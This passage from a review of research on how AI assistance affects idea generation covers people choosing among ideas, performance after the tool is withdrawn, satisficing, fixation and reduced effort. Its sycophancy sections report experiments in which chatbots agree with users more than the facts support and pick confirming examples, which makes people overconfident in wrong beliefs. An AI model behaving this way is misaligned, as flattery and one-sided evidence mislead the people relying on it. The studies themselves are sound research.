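The researchers suggest several reasons why AI users chose less well, though the experiment tested none of them. A chatbot that tends to agree with people may have made them too sure of their first ideas, whereas a colleague would have raised objections. People may also absorb an idea less deeply when AI helped write it, and so find it harder to criticise. Reading an AI's explanations may also discourage people from judging for themselves. The first explanation seems to conflict with the finding that AI users had lower expectations of their proposals, although someone can doubt that their proposal will beat their colleagues' and still be too attached to it.

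The AI users' ideas may also have been harder to tell apart. The gap between the best and worst idea was about the same in every group, but accuracy in picking the best idea depends more on the gap between it and the next best. Ideas scoring 8, 5, 5, 4 and 3 have the same range as ideas scoring 8, 7.8, 7.5, 7 and 3, but the best idea is much easier to miss in the second list, and missing it matters much less. A chatbot can also describe a weak idea as fluently as a strong one, which may remove a useful clue to quality.

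To find out whether AI had weakened people's ability to choose, researchers would have to give everyone the same five ideas, preferably after taking the tool away. In the Procter & Gamble study, people chose from their own lists, and the researchers note that AI users may not have used the tool for this step. Errors in scoring the initial ideas would also make everyone look worse at choosing than they were.

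*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found no such disadvantage among students. For five days, about half of the 61 participants used ChatGPT to list creative uses for everyday objects, while the others worked alone. Each student then picked their most creative idea, and the researchers measured how far it scored below the best idea on that student's list. They compared the groups on novelty and usefulness each day. Eight of the ten comparisons showed no clear difference, and two favoured the ChatGPT users. These results give some reason to doubt that AI users generally choose badly. They aren't good evidence that ChatGPT helped people choose, because if all the ideas on a list have similar scores, any choice will be close to the best.

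### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Both tests count the highest-scoring idea as the best one, but in many experiments the raters see only a written description. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) checked whether such ratings hold up once someone has carried out the idea.

Si and colleagues started with research proposals for new ways of prompting language models, some written by experts and the rest by an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had judged the AI's proposals to be more novel. The team then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one a proposal, 19 from people and 24 from the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

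| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, and the AI ideas lost their lead. They also finished with lower averages, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

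Reviewers who saw only a proposal had to guess whether the method would work, and several said their score assumed it would. Those who saw the finished project could check whether it worked, and they also noticed problems that the proposal reviewers had mostly overlooked, such as high computing costs and missing comparisons with existing methods.

Some of the AI proposals were too ambitious to complete in three months. Six of the 24 called for people to evaluate the results, but the researchers carrying them out used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. Reviewers had been excited about one of these proposals largely because native speakers of different languages would judge the output. In the finished project a language model did the judging, and a reviewer listed this as a weakness. But when Si and colleagues left out all six proposals, the scores of the AI ideas still fell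 significantly more than those of the human ideas.

Researchers spent an average of 113 hours carrying out the human ideas, compared with 94 for the AI ideas, which could have given the human ideas a small advantage. But reviewers saw no difference in code quality or in how closely the projects followed the original proposals.

The early scores were a poor guide to which projects would turn out well, which is more worrying for anyone who has to choose from written proposals. The correlation between an idea's early and later scores ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, depending on the measure and on who had written the idea. These estimates are rough because each group had only about 20 ideas. A correlation would have to be larger than about 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance, so the early scores may still have been moderately useful. Different people also did the two sets of reviews, and experts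 often disagree even about the same document.

The reviewers in this study hadn't used AI to generate ideas, so AI use can't have damaged their judgement. They misjudged the proposals because a written description leaves out much of what decides whether an idea works, and the AI's proposals looked especially good on paper. The same could be true of the AI-assisted proposals at Procter & Gamble, which experts also judged from written descriptions, although a new way of prompting a language model is very different from a new consumer product. The study also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model much weaker than current ones, so it is better evidence about the limits of written proposals than about the quality of AI research ideas today.

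### One minute after the help stops

The other way to test people's judgement and creativity is to take the tool away. Kumar and colleagues did this in two experiments with 1,100 people in total. They preregistered both, meaning they recorded their analysis plans in advance.

In the first experiment, people listed creative uses for objects in three rounds, took a one-minute break, and then did a final round without help. One group had no help in any round. A second group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o in each of the first three rounds. A third group saw seven strategies instead and had to come up with the ideas themselves. The strategies were based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist that suggests steps such as substituting or combining things.

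When they worked alone in the final round, the people who had seen strategies produced ideas that were less original than those of people who had never had help. Their ideas were also less varied, both within each person's list and across the group. The people who had seen ready-made ideas did not clearly differ from the unaided group in the originality, variety or number of their ideas. They also reported finding the final round easier.

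In the first three rounds, when help was available, all the groups scored similarly on originality, and people with strategies wrote fewer ideas than people without help. The common summary that AI boosts people temporarily and then leaves them worse off therefore doesn't fit this experiment well.

In the second experiment, 640 people tried to find a word that links three clue words. For the first three problems, one group saw GPT-4o's answer, another saw hints (words associated with each clue), and a third had no help. After a one-minute break, everyone worked on two more problems alone.

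People who saw the answers did better than the other groups while the answers were available, and about as well as the unaided group afterwards. For people who had seen hints, the success rate on the final problems was 10.6 percentage points below that of the unaided group (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). The correct interval may be somewhat wider, because the analysis appears to treat each person's two answers as if they came from different people.

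This result may be surprising, since hints and strategies leave people to do more of the thinking. Kumar and colleagues offer several possible reasons for it. The hints and strategies took longer to read than the answers, so people may have been more tired by the final round. They may also have come to depend on help they no longer had, or kept trying to follow the checklist from memory. In the final round, people who had seen strategies tended to give ideas more similar to their earlier ones, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

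Kumar and colleagues can't tell a lasting loss of ability from carry-over effects, such as tiredness and leftover habits, because their experiments took only 10 to 12 minutes. Carry-over effects should fade once people have rested or moved on to something else, while a lasting loss would still be there days or weeks later. The AI help was also a fixed list, and people who can question a chatbot may respond differently.

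### The next day and a month later

*When ChatGPT is gone* covers a longer period. Its 61 students worked alone on the first and seventh days. On the five days in between, 31 used ChatGPT with GPT-4 and the other 30 had no help. Each day they listed uses for an object and proposed new features for a product, such as virtual-reality glasses. About a month later, they listed uses for a sponge, again without help.

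ChatGPT users scored much higher while they had the chatbot. On the sixth day, they averaged 39.8 for novelty on the uses task, compared with 14.8 for the other group. These scores are totals for each student's list, so they could raise them by writing more ideas as well as better ones.

On the seventh day, most of the advantage disappeared. The former ChatGPT users scored 17.6 for novelty and the other group 13.0, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The paper's text reports no significant differences that day, but one of its tables shows the former ChatGPT users ahead on the usefulness of their product ideas.

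The results a month later are harder to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. The text reports no difference in novelty, and one table gives nearly equal averages of 2.40 and 2.56, but another table shows a significant difference of 3.69 in favour of the former ChatGPT users. At least one of these results must be wrong or on a different scale, though none shows the former ChatGPT users scoring lower.

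The former ChatGPT users lost a temporary advantage and ended up doing about as well as people who had never had it, as one would expect when anyone stops using a useful tool. These scores don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run". But with only about 30 people in each group, the study would often have missed a loss of less than about 0.7 standard deviations, and a loss close to that size would be serious for someone whose job depends on ideas.

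The evidence that the former users' ideas became more alike is slightly stronger. On the uses task, the average similarity between students' ideas started about the same in both groups (0.35 for the future ChatGPT users and 0.36 for the others). On the seventh day, it was 0.36 for the former users and 0.33 for the others, and a month later it was 0.39 and 0.33.

The paper describes the difference a month later as highly significant, but it comes from one object and a small group of students. The significance test may also exaggerate the evidence if it treats every pair of ideas as independent, and the paper doesn't explain how it handles this. The gap was also larger after a month than on the day after the students stopped, although an effect of those five days should have weakened with time. The students may have kept using ChatGPT in their own work, or the gap may have grown by chance.

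Kumar and colleagues found greater similarity only after people had seen strategies, not after they had seen ready-made ideas. The two studies' results therefore differ on what kind of AI help would cause a lasting effect, if there is one.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people work less hard after losing access to AI, using three experiments on fractions and reading comprehension with 1,222 people. About half could ask GPT-5 for help in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. People could skip any problem without penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

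| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a flaw that probably inflated the gap. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were poor at fractions could pass this check by asking GPT-5. The check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so the comparison group lost more of its weakest members. In the improved version, the researchers tested everyone's ability before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

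In the improved version, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. Kumar and colleagues, who assigned people at random to each kind of help, found instead that hints did more harm than answers. Here people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have done better because they were more motivated. People who had the AI but ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had access to it, which suggests that the groups differed in ways the short ability check missed.

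*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports two problem-solving studies in which people who stayed mentally involved while using AI did better afterwards without it. The design can't show that their involvement was the reason.

None of these 2026 experiments asked people to generate ideas. Fraction problems have right answers, and people get better at them with practice. Persistence may matter differently for ideas, because someone who gives up early still has a list, but a shorter one that may lack the best idea they would have found. Kumar and colleagues counted the ideas people wrote alone and found no clear difference after either kind of AI help.

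### Missed practice and lost ability

People can do worse than an unaided group without having lost any ability. In the experiments on fractions, the people without AI had just solved a series of problems and seen corrections when they got one wrong, while many of the AI users had spent the same time copying answers. The AI users may have missed some practice rather than become worse. Missed practice is a serious problem for a student, but it matters less to an experienced designer who already has the skill.

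People can also do better on their own after AI help. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on an unaided test right after, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The gain faded among students who had AI write for them but not among those who used it as a tutor. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking for information, which may be why they learned more.

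The table shows how long people used AI in each experiment and how soon afterwards they worked without it.

| Source | AI use | Tested alone | Result alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Three rounds of one or two minutes | About a minute later | Worse after hints or strategies, no clear difference after answers or ideas |
| Liu, Christian and colleagues | About ten minutes | Immediately | Fewer problems solved |
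| Contractor and Reyes | One timed assignment | Immediately and a week later | Better, by less after a week |
| *When ChatGPT is gone* | Five days | The next day and about a month later | No worse, but possibly more alike |

The experiments that found a drop in performance all tested people within minutes of the AI help. They are good evidence of a short-term effect, but they can't show whether it lasts, as Liu, Christian and colleagues acknowledge. Of the four studies, only *When ChatGPT is gone* tested people's ideas after more than a few minutes.

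Longer studies exist for other kinds of work. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) review research on the skills people keep after using AI, and say that most of it covers minutes to weeks. One exception is a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers. While the lawyers had AI, it improved the juniors' drafting more than the seniors'. But on a later task without AI, the advantage of having used it was mainly among the seniors, and the juniors did no better on average than those who hadn't used it. Perhaps only the seniors knew enough to learn from the AI's drafts.

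Riva and colleagues also describe customer-support staff who kept part of their productivity gains when their AI assistant stopped working. The evidence most suggestive of lost ability comes from medicine. After a group of doctors began routinely using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were experienced, so missed training is an unlikely explanation. But they were not randomly assigned to use AI, and other changes over the same period, such as a different mix of patients, could have caused the fall. The system also only highlighted possible growths on a screen, which is a very different task from suggesting ideas for a new product.

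## Why do people settle for what the AI suggests?

Gohar and Utley report that most of their ChatGPT teams stopped at the first good-enough answer. Many AI users at Procter & Gamble handed in proposals made up mostly of the tool's sentences. People may do this because they stop searching too soon, repeat an old habit, get stuck on the first example they see, mistake good writing for a good idea, try to save effort, or believe a chatbot that agrees with them.

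Experiments on idea generation support only some of these explanations. One measured how much people themselves contributed when brainstorming with AI, and a few others offer limited evidence about people getting stuck on examples. Evidence for the remaining explanations comes mainly from interviews or from studies of other tasks, such as answering factual questions.

### Stopping at the first good-enough idea

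Satisficing means stopping the search at the first option that seems good enough. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s to describe how people decide when they can't examine every option. A chatbot may encourage satisficing because it gives a plausible, readable answer within seconds. If that answer seems good enough, the user has no obvious reason to ask for another.

An invented example shows how accepting the first good-enough idea can limit the improvement from AI. Suppose ideas average 5.0 out of 10 without AI and 5.5 with it, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both cases, and someone accepts the first idea that scores at least 6. On average, she considers about four ideas without AI and chooses one that scores 6.9. With AI, she considers fewer than three and chooses one that scores 7.0. The average idea is half a point better, but her choice is only about a tenth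 of a point better, because most of the benefit is the time she saves by considering fewer ideas. If she had always considered five ideas and picked the best, her choice would have improved by the full half point.

Saving time can be sensible, and for a routine problem it may be the whole reason to use a chatbot. But when ideas take less time to produce, it is usually worth looking at more of them. If her best idea so far scores 6, one more AI idea will improve on it by about 0.4 points on average, counting ideas that are no better as zero. That is worth a few seconds of her time, though perhaps not another half-hour meeting.

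Satisficing fits Utley's description of teams that settled on an idea within about five minutes. However, the five-minute figure comes from an interview, and he and Gohar don't report measured times. A proper test would record when people stop, ask a random half of them to continue, and check whether those people find something better.

### Repeating a familiar method

Utley told ai:sight that the teams' behaviour was an example of the Einstellung effect, which he described as settling for good enough as quickly as possible. That description is closer to satisficing, because the Einstellung effect is the tendency to keep using a familiar method when a better one is available.

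Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about water jars. In one, jar A holds 21 units, jar B holds 127 and jar C holds 3, and the task is to measure out exactly 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice:

B − A − 2C = 127 − 21 − 6 = 100

Luchins gave people five practice puzzles that all needed the same long method. They then got puzzles with an easier solution, such as measuring 20 units of water with jars that hold 23, 49 and 3. The long method still works (fill the 49-unit jar, then pour off 23 once and 3 twice), but so does filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3. Most people who had done the practice puzzles used the long method, while nearly everyone who had not done them used the short one.

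Another puzzle had a simple solution but couldn't be solved by the old method. An example of this kind of puzzle is getting 25 units from jars A, B and C, which hold 28, 76 and 3 units, where A − C works but B − A − 2C gives 42. Under ordinary conditions, 58% of the people who had practised the old method failed the puzzle. When Luchins put a school class under severe time pressure, 97% failed. The warning "Don't be blind" led more than half of those who received it to use the simplest solution on the remaining puzzles.

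Satisficing saves effort, but Luchins's participants did more work than they needed to because their experience had stopped them from noticing an easier method. They also didn't settle for a worse answer, since both methods gave the right amount of water.

Gohar's explanation in the same interview is closer to a real Einstellung effect. He said decades of using search engines have conditioned people to type a question and expect the perfect answer. If so, the teams were applying a method that had worked well on Google to a tool that works better with follow-up questions. Gohar and Utley didn't test this, for example by checking whether people with stronger search habits asked fewer follow-up questions.

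Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found similar repetition in how people use chatbots. They randomly assigned people to do two short tasks with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. People who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. In another of the team's experiments, easy tasks took about ten seconds longer with AI, so many people were repeating a slower method.

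This could be an Einstellung effect, but people may also have learned from the first two tasks how the chat window worked, or come to think that the researchers wanted them to use it. The easy tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, also have little to do with finding ideas. In research on idea generation, the closest parallel is Kumar and colleagues' suggestion, based on weak evidence, that people kept following a brainstorming checklist after the help had ended.

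### Getting stuck on an example

People can fixate on an example without any practice or past success. For example, a team might ask a chatbot how to keep its customers, read a suggestion for a loyalty app, and then find that every new idea is some kind of app. The team may search for an hour and still not get away from the first suggestion, so telling the team to keep looking might stop satisficing but not fixation.

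*Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) gives some evidence that AI suggestions can both narrow and broaden people's thinking. In this experiment, 75 people, nearly all informatics students, spent ten minutes thinking of ways to reduce food waste. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to an app with a button that produced three ideas at a time from GPT-3.5. One person in this group felt that the AI was "governing" their thoughts, and another said it had steered their focus towards its suggestions. Others said the suggestions had opened up areas they hadn't considered.

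The researchers also sorted the students' ideas for cutting waste into categories. Not counting ideas copied from the AI, students with the app covered about as many categories as students without it. This result doesn't support strong fixation, which should have kept their own ideas within fewer categories. But it doesn't rule it out, because the experiment was too small to detect modest differences, and two ideas in the same category can be very similar or quite different.

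Doshi and Hauser's story experiment provides better evidence that examples influence people, since stories by writers with access to GPT-4's ideas resembled those ideas more closely than stories by writers without access. But a writer who uses a suggestion because they like it isn't fixated on it. Researchers could test for fixation by asking people to avoid the AI's suggestions and checking whether features of those suggestions still appear in their ideas.

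### When a suggestion looks finished

A chatbot can make any proposal long and well organised within seconds. If people still treat length and organisation as signs of quality, they may accept an idea they would have questioned in rough notes.

AI made proposals longer at Procter & Gamble. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that people working alone with AI wrote nearly 890 words on average, about 500 more than people working alone without it. Pairs with AI averaged about 925 words. Without AI, pairs wrote only about 30 words more than people working alone.

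Many participants kept more than 75% of the tool's text, but that doesn't mean they accepted it passively. An engineer might tell the tool that customers dislike how a razor handle slips when wet, reject four drafts, correct a mistake about the material in the fifth, and paste in the sixth. Her proposal could score close to 100% on the researchers' measure because the tool wrote the sentences, even though she identified the problem, judged the drafts and corrected the mistake. A colleague who pasted in the first draft without reading it could get the same score.

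The researchers saved every prompt and response, so counting the drafts people requested and checking what they changed between drafts could help distinguish the engineer from her colleague. But the records wouldn't show whether someone who accepted a first draft had read it carefully and rightly decided it was good.

Experiments on factual questions give clearer evidence that presentation affects people's judgement. The wording of an explanation matters, as well as its length, which Koch discusses. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that people were least confident in an AI's answers when the explanation began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", more confident when the AI was "somewhat sure", and most confident when it expressed no doubt.

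*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to showing why people settle for an AI's suggestion. People relied on an AI's answer more when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, people answered only 17.2% of the questions correctly, fewer than when it came without one. They were also less likely to ask a follow-up question. An explanation could therefore encourage satisficing by making the first answer seem complete.

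It's less clear that good writing has the same effect with ideas. In Terwiesch and colleagues' study, having GPT-4 rewrite students' product ideas made no clear difference to how raters judged them, but the raters were judging other people's ideas and couldn't ask for more ideas. A more direct test would be to give users the same AI ideas as either rough notes or finished paragraphs, then count how many more they request before choosing one.

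### Doing less of the work

People may also accept AI suggestions because coming up with their own takes effort. In a 2025 survey of knowledge workers (people whose jobs mainly involve handling information), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues found that workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

The survey can't show that trust made people think less. They may have trusted AI most on easy tasks, where there was less to check. The survey also relied on people's own accounts of their thinking, a common problem in this field. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 empirical papers. Only 21 concerned recent AI tools, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports.

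The food-waste experiment measured what people did as well as what they said. Students who worked alone wrote a median of five ideas, while those who used the AI wrote a median of four ideas of their own. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers urge caution because it was smaller than their study could reliably detect. The students' own ideas were about equally novel and useful in both groups.

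Some students described making less effort. One wrote "I became lazy", and another saw no need to come up with new ideas when the AI was available. None of the 37 students who had the AI claimed full responsibility for their list of ideas, and only six claimed it for the final selection. Psychologists have long found that people in groups work less hard when they feel less responsible or think their contribution is unnecessary, an effect called social loafing. *Timing Matters* (2025) describes similar comments from another idea-generation experiment, in which 15 participants attributed their lack of confidence and laziness to the AI's ability and convenience.

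However, the students with the AI reported about as much mental load as the others. Reading and judging suggestions also takes work, and within a fixed ten minutes it leaves less time for writing. One student called it "less Brainstorming, more likely a reading task". Students who requested more suggestions wrote fewer ideas of their own, which is consistent with shifting their effort from writing to reading rather than reducing it.

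The students didn't accept everything they read, either. They requested suggestions 206 times, which at three per request comes to about 618 ideas, and copied 177 of them, or a little under 30%.

Using the AI's ideas generally helped the students. Those with the AI had a median of seven ideas covering five categories, including suggestions they copied, compared with five ideas covering three categories for students working alone. Among the ideas that students shortlisted as their best, judges who didn't know the source gave the AI's ideas a median of 4.0 out of 7 for novelty and the students' own ideas 2.8. The AI's ideas also scored higher for usefulness, and students who shortlisted more of them tended to have better shortlists. Students with the AI did less of the thinking but didn't end up with worse ideas, so their smaller contribution isn't evidence of overreliance.

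The researchers use the term "smart loafing" for putting in less effort to save mental resources and work more efficiently. Yu and colleagues found that people often don't know how much they are saving, and whether the loafing is smart depends partly on knowing this.

Yu and colleagues ran three studies with 2,691 people, using 24 short tasks that ranged from simple arithmetic to editing and writing. One group was asked whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI, and they chose AI for 33% of the tasks. A separate group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it for 47% of them. The gap was wider for the easier tasks, where the first group chose AI for 20% and the second used it for 38%.

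The paper describes this as people underestimating their own AI use. But the two figures come from different people, so the study can't show that any individual guessed wrong. The first group also stated a preference, which isn't quite a prediction. Someone may prefer to do a sum in her head but still use a chatbot that is already open.

The results on time are more convincing. People expected AI to save them an average of 56 seconds per task, but it saved only seven to eight seconds. Typing the request took longer than reading the reply, even though people copied 41% of their requests directly from the task instructions. On the easier tasks, they could have finished sooner without AI.

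In the experiment that assigned people to use AI or work alone, people rated their effort at 1.74 on a 7-point scale with AI and 2.36 without it. They had expected AI to save more effort than it did. Some people may therefore accept a slower method because it feels easier, and this could happen with ideas too. But AI probably saves much more time there, because thinking of twenty product ideas takes much longer than asking a chatbot for them.

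### Agreeable chatbots and growing certainty

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or praise its user more than the facts support, could make people settle for an early idea. If the chatbot praised the idea, gave reasons to like it and left out its weaknesses, the user would feel surer of it without learning whether it is good.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this could happen even to a perfectly logical person who has no wish to be flattered. Their argument uses Bayes' rule, which describes how belief in a hypothesis should change after seeing an example:

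new belief in a hypothesis ∝ probability of the example if the hypothesis is true × old belief

Suppose someone is trying to guess a rule for sets of three numbers. She thinks "even numbers" and "even numbers that rise by two" are equally likely, but she tells a chatbot that she favours the second. Of the 500 possible sets that fit the first rule, 50 also fit the second. The true rule is "even numbers".

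An agreeable chatbot picks an example that fits a user's guess about the rule, such as 8-10-12. She assumes it chose at random from all the sets the true rule allows. That set would have a 1 in 50 chance of being chosen under her rule but only a 1 in 500 chance under the true rule, which is broader, so her belief in the wrong rule rises from 50% to 91%. A second example of the same kind raises it to 99%. If the chatbot had really chosen at random, nine examples out of ten would have broken her rule and shown her it was wrong.

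Batista and Griffiths also prove that such conversations don't bring a group of people closer to the truth on average. Those who start with the wrong rule become surer of it, and those who start with the right one tend to as well, but average belief in each rule stays the same.

An experiment tested the idea with 557 people and GPT-5.1. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the true rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, people stated a rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The AI gave them a new example between rounds. The table shows how many found the rule and how their confidence changed from the first round to the last.

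| Examples from the AI | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary chatbot, with no instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. No group worked without AI, but the results with random examples show how much people could have learned from a less agreeable source. People who saw random examples became far less confident, which was reasonable because most still hadn't found the rule.

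A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to praise people's thinking and make them feel intelligent. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so praise alone doesn't explain the ordinary chatbot's poor result. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reached a similar conclusion about political conversations. In its three experiments, with 3,285 people, short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more certain and more extreme, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. One-sided facts caused the change in certainty, and praise mainly made the conversations more enjoyable.

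The agreeable chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, which looks like overplacement. Few other results connect a chatbot's agreeableness directly to how people rate themselves. However, these ratings were of general traits, and a person could feel more intelligent after a political discussion without thinking better of her product ideas.

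*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports comparable results for personal disputes. In experiments with 2,405 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) tested novices on problem-solving tasks. A less sycophantic chatbot corrected or weakened more of their mistaken beliefs than a more sycophantic one did.

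### When agreement did less harm

Many of these experiments compared an agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one, which shows whether agreeableness matters but not whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including how to invest money and how much to give to a stranger.

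People first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without AI, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the person's first leaning than against it. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that this level of sycophancy was typical.

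People who leaned in opposite directions moved closer together when they used a chatbot, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted the opposite. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, so agreeableness had an effect. But it didn't control the outcome, because even that version didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot.

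Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the chatbot's replies outweighed its bias. People who talked to the ordinary chatbot became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, by 0.14 standard deviations on questions with right answers and 0.12 on questions of preference. Their accuracy on the questions with right answers also improved, by 0.12 standard deviations. People who become more confident after talking to an agreeable chatbot can therefore also become more accurate.

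Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that a chatbot's agreeableness had little effect on average confidence. They randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. Overall, confidence rose by about 0.4 points on a 5-point scale, with no clear difference between the versions.

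People's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first chatbot, compared with 3.6% for the chatbot without special instructions. But it also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the strongly sycophantic version, so confidence didn't consistently fall less often when the chatbot was more agreeable. People also rated the accuracy-first chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying, which gives them a reason to avoid feedback that might help.

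A second experiment by Naveed and Fain used a task closer to developing an idea. In it, 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the four chatbots and revised their drafts. People added about 15 words after feedback from the accuracy-first chatbot and about 7 after feedback from the mildly sycophantic one. This could mean that gentler feedback made people settle sooner, but the final emails didn't differ clearly in quality. The emails were complaints about headphones and a noisy neighbour, so there may have been little left to improve.

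None of these sycophancy experiments asked people to generate ideas, and agreement may matter less at that stage. Batista and Griffiths point out that people doing creative work often want the AI to follow their lead. A novelist who asks for ten more plots like her first one may be pleased to get them. Agreement is probably more dangerous when she asks which plot is best, because she then needs to hear what is wrong with her favourite.

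## Which ways of working with AI give better results?

Much of the advice on using AI for ideas tells people to do more of the thinking themselves. Researchers have tested several ways to encourage this, but some measured the quality or variety of the ideas, while others measured people's confidence or what they could do later without AI. Methods that improved one of these outcomes often had no effect on another, or had not been tested for it.

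### Thinking alone first

The simplest method is to write down some ideas before opening the chatbot. *Timing Matters* describes a test of this in which 60 people came up with points supporting a health claim, such as that urine can make a jellyfish sting hurt more. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4 from the start. The other half could open it only after writing at least three ideas of their own.

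Average creative self-efficacy fell from 5.09 to 4.63 on a 7-point scale among people who had the AI from the start, but barely changed among those who got it later (5.36 to 5.30). The later group was already slightly more confident before the task, so the difference between the two changes (about 0.4 points) is a fairer estimate of the effect than the gap at the end (about 0.7 points). However, the paper tests each group's change separately, and a significant fall in only one group doesn't establish that the changes differed.

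The effects on the ideas were less clear. People who got the AI later submitted ideas that shared fewer words with its suggestions, with an average overlap score of 0.65, compared with 0.90 for those who got it earlier. The study's design explains part of this difference, because the later group wrote their first three ideas before seeing any suggestions. They also submitted more ideas, an average of 5.6 compared with 3.9, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The variety within each person's list didn't differ clearly between the groups, and no one rated the quality of the ideas.

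People who thought first and got the AI later spent about 12 minutes on the task, compared with just under 10 for the others, though times varied so much that this difference could be chance. They also felt more ownership of the result (5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.0), so they don't seem to have resented the extra work.

The best evidence that starting alone improves idea quality is still Girotra and colleagues' experiment, in which groups of students had better ideas when members began by working alone. But those students had no AI, so nobody knows whether the benefit is as large when a chatbot replaces the group.

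### Questions, suggestions or rewriting

A chatbot can also leave more or less of the work to its user. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, randomly assigned 486 people to work with one of four versions of GPT-4.1 or with no AI. Everyone had to find a new use for a car's existing features, such as its cameras or speakers. The chatbot worked in one of these ways:

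- **Rewriting:** the person wrote an idea of up to ten words, and the chatbot turned it into a more original and useful one in a single step.
- **Suggestions:** the chatbot responded to the person's idea with three alternatives, then suggested three ways to develop it.
- **Questions:** the chatbot offered facts and analogies from other fields to prompt alternative ideas, then asked questions about the one the person chose.
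- **Ordinary chat:** the person could use the chatbot however they liked.

Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated each idea for originality and usefulness. In a second experiment, 640 people invented a product for British students that would cost less than £40, and students rated the ideas. The table shows the quality of ideas relative to those from people without AI, in standard deviations. For the car experiment, it also shows how much people felt the idea was theirs and how hard they found the task.

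| Chatbot's role | Quality, car task | Quality, student product | Ownership, out of 7 | Mental effort, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | +0.36 | +0.49 | 5.7 | 60 |
| Suggestions | +0.13 | +0.04 | 5.2 | 58 |
| Rewriting | +0.55 | +0.50 | 5.0 | 41 |
| Ordinary chat | +0.02 | −0.08 | 5.0 | 50 |
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 6.1 | 57 |

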